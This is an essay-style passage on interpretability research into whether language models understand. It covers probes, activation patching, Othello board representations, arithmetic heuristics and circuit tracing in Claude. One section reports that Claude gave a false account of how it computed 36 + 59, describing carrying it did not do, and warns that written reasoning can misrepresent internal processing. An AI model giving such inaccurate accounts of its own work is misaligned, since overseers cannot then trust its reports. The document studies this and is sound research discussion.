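A probe alone proves little about how a model works, because it can recover information the model doesn't use. Suppose the value along one direction in a model's vectors grows with the first number in a sum, and the value along another grows with the second. A probe that adds the two readings will recover the sum, even if the model never adds anything. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes may recover several descriptions of the same situation from one layer without showing which one the model relies on. What a probe detects also depends on the examples researchers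 use to fit it. A probe fit to texts about politicians may detect politics, or people in general, rather than politicians specifically.

Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether a model uses it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* using activation patching. They ran a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and saved the output of each part of the model. Then they ran "226 − 68 =", but replaced one part's output with its saved output from the first prompt. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part matters to the answer.

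A circuit is a group of parts in a model that together perform a task. Researchers can test a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and checking whether the model still gets the right answers. Two tasks may use many of the same parts in different ways, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) relies on causal tests across tasks as well as counts of shared parts.

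### A network that tracks the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't read the state of the board directly from a list of moves. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, similar to GPT-2, only on lists of moves. It reliably predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training. About a quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

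Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found out what the network was doing. Li's team trained probes for all 64 squares. Linear probes like the formula above did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. That left some doubt, because a complex probe can compute part of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues then guessed that the network tracked "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and linear probes for those categories were almost perfect.

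Both teams then changed the representation. When they flipped a disc in the network's internal state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The list of moves it had been given was the same as before, so it must have been using its representation of the board. This is much stronger evidence than the probes provided, and hard to reconcile with the view that the network only learned which moves tend to follow which. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard found very similar board representations in larger and more recent language models.

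Later work found that the network updates its representation of the board partly through narrow rules, such as one that changes certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbours are occupied. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on this representation and more on shortcuts.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello networks and gave them small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, its errors often left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense, since its original training rewarded only predicting moves.

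Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the networks don't use the board on new tasks seems too strong given another of their results. They trained a network to identify which colour had more discs. A network that had first been trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without that training. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a good deal about the board that it could use for another task.

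### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined arithmetic in four language models, including two versions of Llama 3. They used only problems that the models answered correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the models' performance. In each later layer, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) were enough.

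Most of those neurons do something simple. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely to be the model's answer. To see how such neurons could together produce the exact answer to 226 − 68, suppose a second neuron raises the likelihood of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers from 155 to 165. The only number that all three make more likely is 158. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this general kind. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorized table.

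This looks rather like the hybrid that Block thought might converse as well as most people and be no smarter than his lookup-table machine. But about half a million additions have a total of 1,000 or less, and the researchers' analysis for each operation covered only 3,200 neurons. A system that does so many sums with so few parts is using regularities in arithmetic, even if piecemeal. Unlike the carrying device, though, it can't handle longer numbers by repeating the same step.

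Networks can also learn an exact procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny one to add modulo 113, which means that totals wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it scores each possible answer c by summing

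cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five different whole numbers k. For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. With k = 1 alone, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With k = 40, say, it would score −0.61. Using several values of k therefore makes the right answer stand out.

The network made this transition only when its training also penalized large weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of memorized answers. A language model learns many subjects at once and has much more room for shortcuts. The fact that a network can discover a rule is therefore weak evidence that a language model has discovered one for any particular subject.

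### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then drew graphs of how the active features affect one another and the answer. Because the second network only approximates Claude, each graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing the corresponding states in Claude itself. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in detail.

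For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate could be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer, so the model doesn't need to carry.

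When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But they found the same features active as before, so Claude had described the schoolbook method rather than the one it used. This is the reverse of a potemkin, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it. The researchers think Claude learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, and nothing in training required them to match its own calculations.

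The last-digit path contains a small table, but so does the carrying device. The model also uses its table in texts where nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 is active, for example, in a text that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, so the year of publication should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. To use its table here, the model first has to recognize that the citation calls for addition, and the researchers don't yet know how it does that.

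### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Claude could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph suggested that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make Austin a more likely answer. A more direct path from Dallas had the same effect.

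To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered Sacramento. Dallas was still in the prompt, so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. The original answer must have depended at least partly on an intermediate state that represents Texas.

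Another experiment bears on Searle's claim that the Chinese subsystem in his room knows only which squiggles follow which. Claude completed sentences asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, while separate features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the word for "cold" in each language. When they replaced the features for opposites, it gave a synonym of "small". The second change needed features at six times their normal strength, so it may have pushed the model into an unusual state. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the model processes Chinese symbols without connecting them to what it does with English ones.

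Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even for these successes, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A critic may reasonably suspect that the model's processing of the other three quarters is messier.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

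The best-known negative result comes from Vafa and colleagues. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

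F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

After training the network further on a small number of correct forces, they asked it to predict the rest, and its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best fit its predictions, one sample of solar systems gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and four other samples gave four different formulas, all of them nonsense. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple model that they had given the true masses, positions and velocities.

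Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. They conclude that the network uses heuristics that don't generalize, which fairly describes how it handled forces. But the simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each followed an ellipse, and a network can predict ellipses without a theory of gravity.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also found a more mundane cause. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate token for each, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this very well, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

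What the network represented then depended on how far back it could look. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Newton's laws explain why two positions might have this effect. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

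r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has very little history to fit a curve to, but it can make a good prediction if it works out a(t).

This shows that the original failure was not a general limit of such networks, but it is less impressive than rediscovering Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used probes to find a representation of force but didn't alter it, so we don't know whether the network used it. Every planet orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Giving the network only two positions was also a hint taken from Newton's physics. The network given a longer history made better predictions, so learning the ellipse worked better for this task.

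Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, described the forces only as "outcomes", and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. All three models had presumably read about Newton's law of gravitation many times, so the difficulty was probably in recognizing that it applied. GPT-6 Astra has succeeded on well-defined calculations, but these don't test whether a model can recognize which law applies.

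### What carries over to newer models

The arithmetic findings have held up fairly well so far. Claude's estimate of size and its separate treatment of the last digit closely resemble the heuristics in Llama 3. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) again found that attention moves information and other layers combine it, a division of labour missing from models that were bad at arithmetic. The claim that such networks can't represent the forces behind an orbit has not held up. But most of the detailed tracing was done on models from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind today's best. This work is good evidence that these mechanisms can arise in language models, but weaker evidence of how much newer models depend on them.

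Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 immediately, but a reasoning model can write out each column and the carried 1 before it answers. Each step it writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it may actually use the schoolbook method to get the answer. However, Lindsey and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal reasoning. A model could compute 95 in its first few layers and then write out steps that lead there. Researchers could check this by changing a digit in the written steps and seeing whether the final answer changes.

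### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

| Level | What the model connects | Main evidence | A weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Claude's state for the Golden Gate Bridge | The tools that find such states can also pick out statistical artefacts |
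| State of the world | Things and facts about them | The Othello board, and factual links such as Michael Jordan's to basketball | Othello is a small closed world with perfect information |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | The network that adds modulo 113 | The network was tiny and learned nothing else |

In full-sized language models, the evidence is strongest for the conceptual level. For example, one state responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon that represents eyes in ":)", and to computer code that draws them. Statistics about neighbouring words could hardly explain all of these responses.

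At the second level, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish fixed facts from changing situations. A model can store a fact in its weights, so that a state for the Golden Gate Bridge activates one for San Francisco. In Othello, the board changes with every move while the network's weights stay fixed, so the network must work out the new position each time and keep it in its vectors.

The third level is the most demanding, and the evidence for it in full-sized language models is thinner. Beckmann and Queloz mention circuits in such models that compare numbers or track the length of a line, but their main example is the tiny network. They also distinguish learning a rule in training from working out a new one on the spot, which they say is typically harder for language models.

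They warn against concluding from these findings that a model generally understands the text it produces. A model has room for many methods, and training does little to remove the bad ones, so it develops what they call a "motley mix" that runs in parallel. For example, researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other methods can override it, so the model may still reject a valid argument because its premises sound absurd.

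Some evidence suggests that reasoning and recitation can be separated within a model's weights. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) distinguished weights that matter across many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became much worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact. This gives some support to the view that reasoning in these models is more than recitation, although it doesn't establish how good the reasoning is.

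### The same findings, opposite verdicts

Critics read much of this evidence as proof that language models don't understand. Melanie Mitchell describes the models as combining heuristics, and François Chollet says they reuse templates learned in training. Beckmann and Queloz reply that these criticisms mainly challenge a model's ability to find new rules, and that a template can still embody a real grasp of structure. The method for adding modulo 113 is a template in Chollet's sense, and it is hard to say what a better grasp of that operation would be.

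The critics' case is stronger where models use shortcuts that fail when the problem changes slightly. But a wrong answer doesn't by itself show which part of the processing failed. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict that the person would expect chocolate, but it often failed on versions in which the bag was transparent. Tomer Ullman took such errors as a sign that language models probably can't track what people believe. Other researchers later found that many of the errors disappeared when they stated in the prompt that people can see through a transparent bag. The model may have failed to recognize that the person could see the popcorn, rather than failed to track what the person believed.

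Some of the disagreement is about how much one good mechanism should count. Someone who calls a model a bag of heuristics is describing most of what the model does on a subject, while Beckmann and Queloz are often describing the best mechanism anyone has found in it. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. For example, the Texas features and the direct path from Dallas to Austin both contributed to a single answer.

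The Othello network was rewarded only for predicting moves, but it learned to represent the board because doing so helped it predict them. It is a clear counterexample to a weaker argument against understanding, that the models learned only to predict the next token. Keller and Eisenmann call this argument a misconception about optimization.

### People by the same standard

Few people would pass a test that excluded shortcuts. Most of us memorized that 6 + 9 is 15, and many would add 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and subtracting 1. People also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which psychologists call belief bias.

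People do not always know how they reached a decision either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied it when the researchers suggested it. Like Claude, the shoppers gave a plausible but false explanation.

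However, someone who has just added 36 and 59 on paper can usually tell you whether they carried. People report their deliberate steps fairly well but are bad at reporting what happens within a step. Nobody can describe how they recall that 6 + 9 is 15, for example. Claude computed 95 in a single pass through its layers, so its false report of carrying is more like a person's ignorance of how recall works than a lie about written work. Claude is odd in that it fits a whole addition inside one step and then described steps it hadn't taken.

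Beckmann and Queloz see a deeper difference in that people can notice when a shortcut is failing and override it, and they look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think language models don't strive for this kind of simplicity, so we can't trust a model's success on one problem to carry over to the next as we would a person's. This is a good reason for caution, but it compares people at their best with models at their most typical. Most people can catch a ball, though very few have ever looked for the principles behind falling objects. A reasoning model that checks its work and starts again is also overriding a failed attempt, although researchers would have to trace how it does so before we could say it resembles what people do.

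If shortcuts and false self-reports ruled out understanding, they would rule it out in people too. The comparison removes that objection to the models, but it doesn't show that the models understand, because understanding could require something else that only people have.

### What changing a state can settle

A language model is too small to be a pure lookup table, and the experiments give more direct evidence that it isn't one. Changing the group of features that stands for Texas was enough to make Claude answer Sacramento, whereas Block's table has no single place that stands for Texas. Lin is right that calling such models mere parrots trivializes what they can do.

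Functionalists can use these results more directly. The Texas features play part of the role of a belief that Dallas is in Texas, because the word "Dallas" activates them and they help to produce the right capital. A functionalist would also want to know whether changing the same features alters answers about the governor, the time zone and the drive to Houston. The feature for 6 + 9 comes closer to having this range of effects, since it affects both plain sums and the dates of journals. Block's standard of richness remains too vague to apply.

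For Searle, the findings don't bear on the question. Suppose his operator is running Claude by hand and has reached the step where the Texas features are active. A researcher passes him a note with instructions to replace certain numbers. He replaces them, finishes the arithmetic, and hands out the tokens for "Sacramento". He has performed the whole experiment without knowing that anyone was asking about a city.
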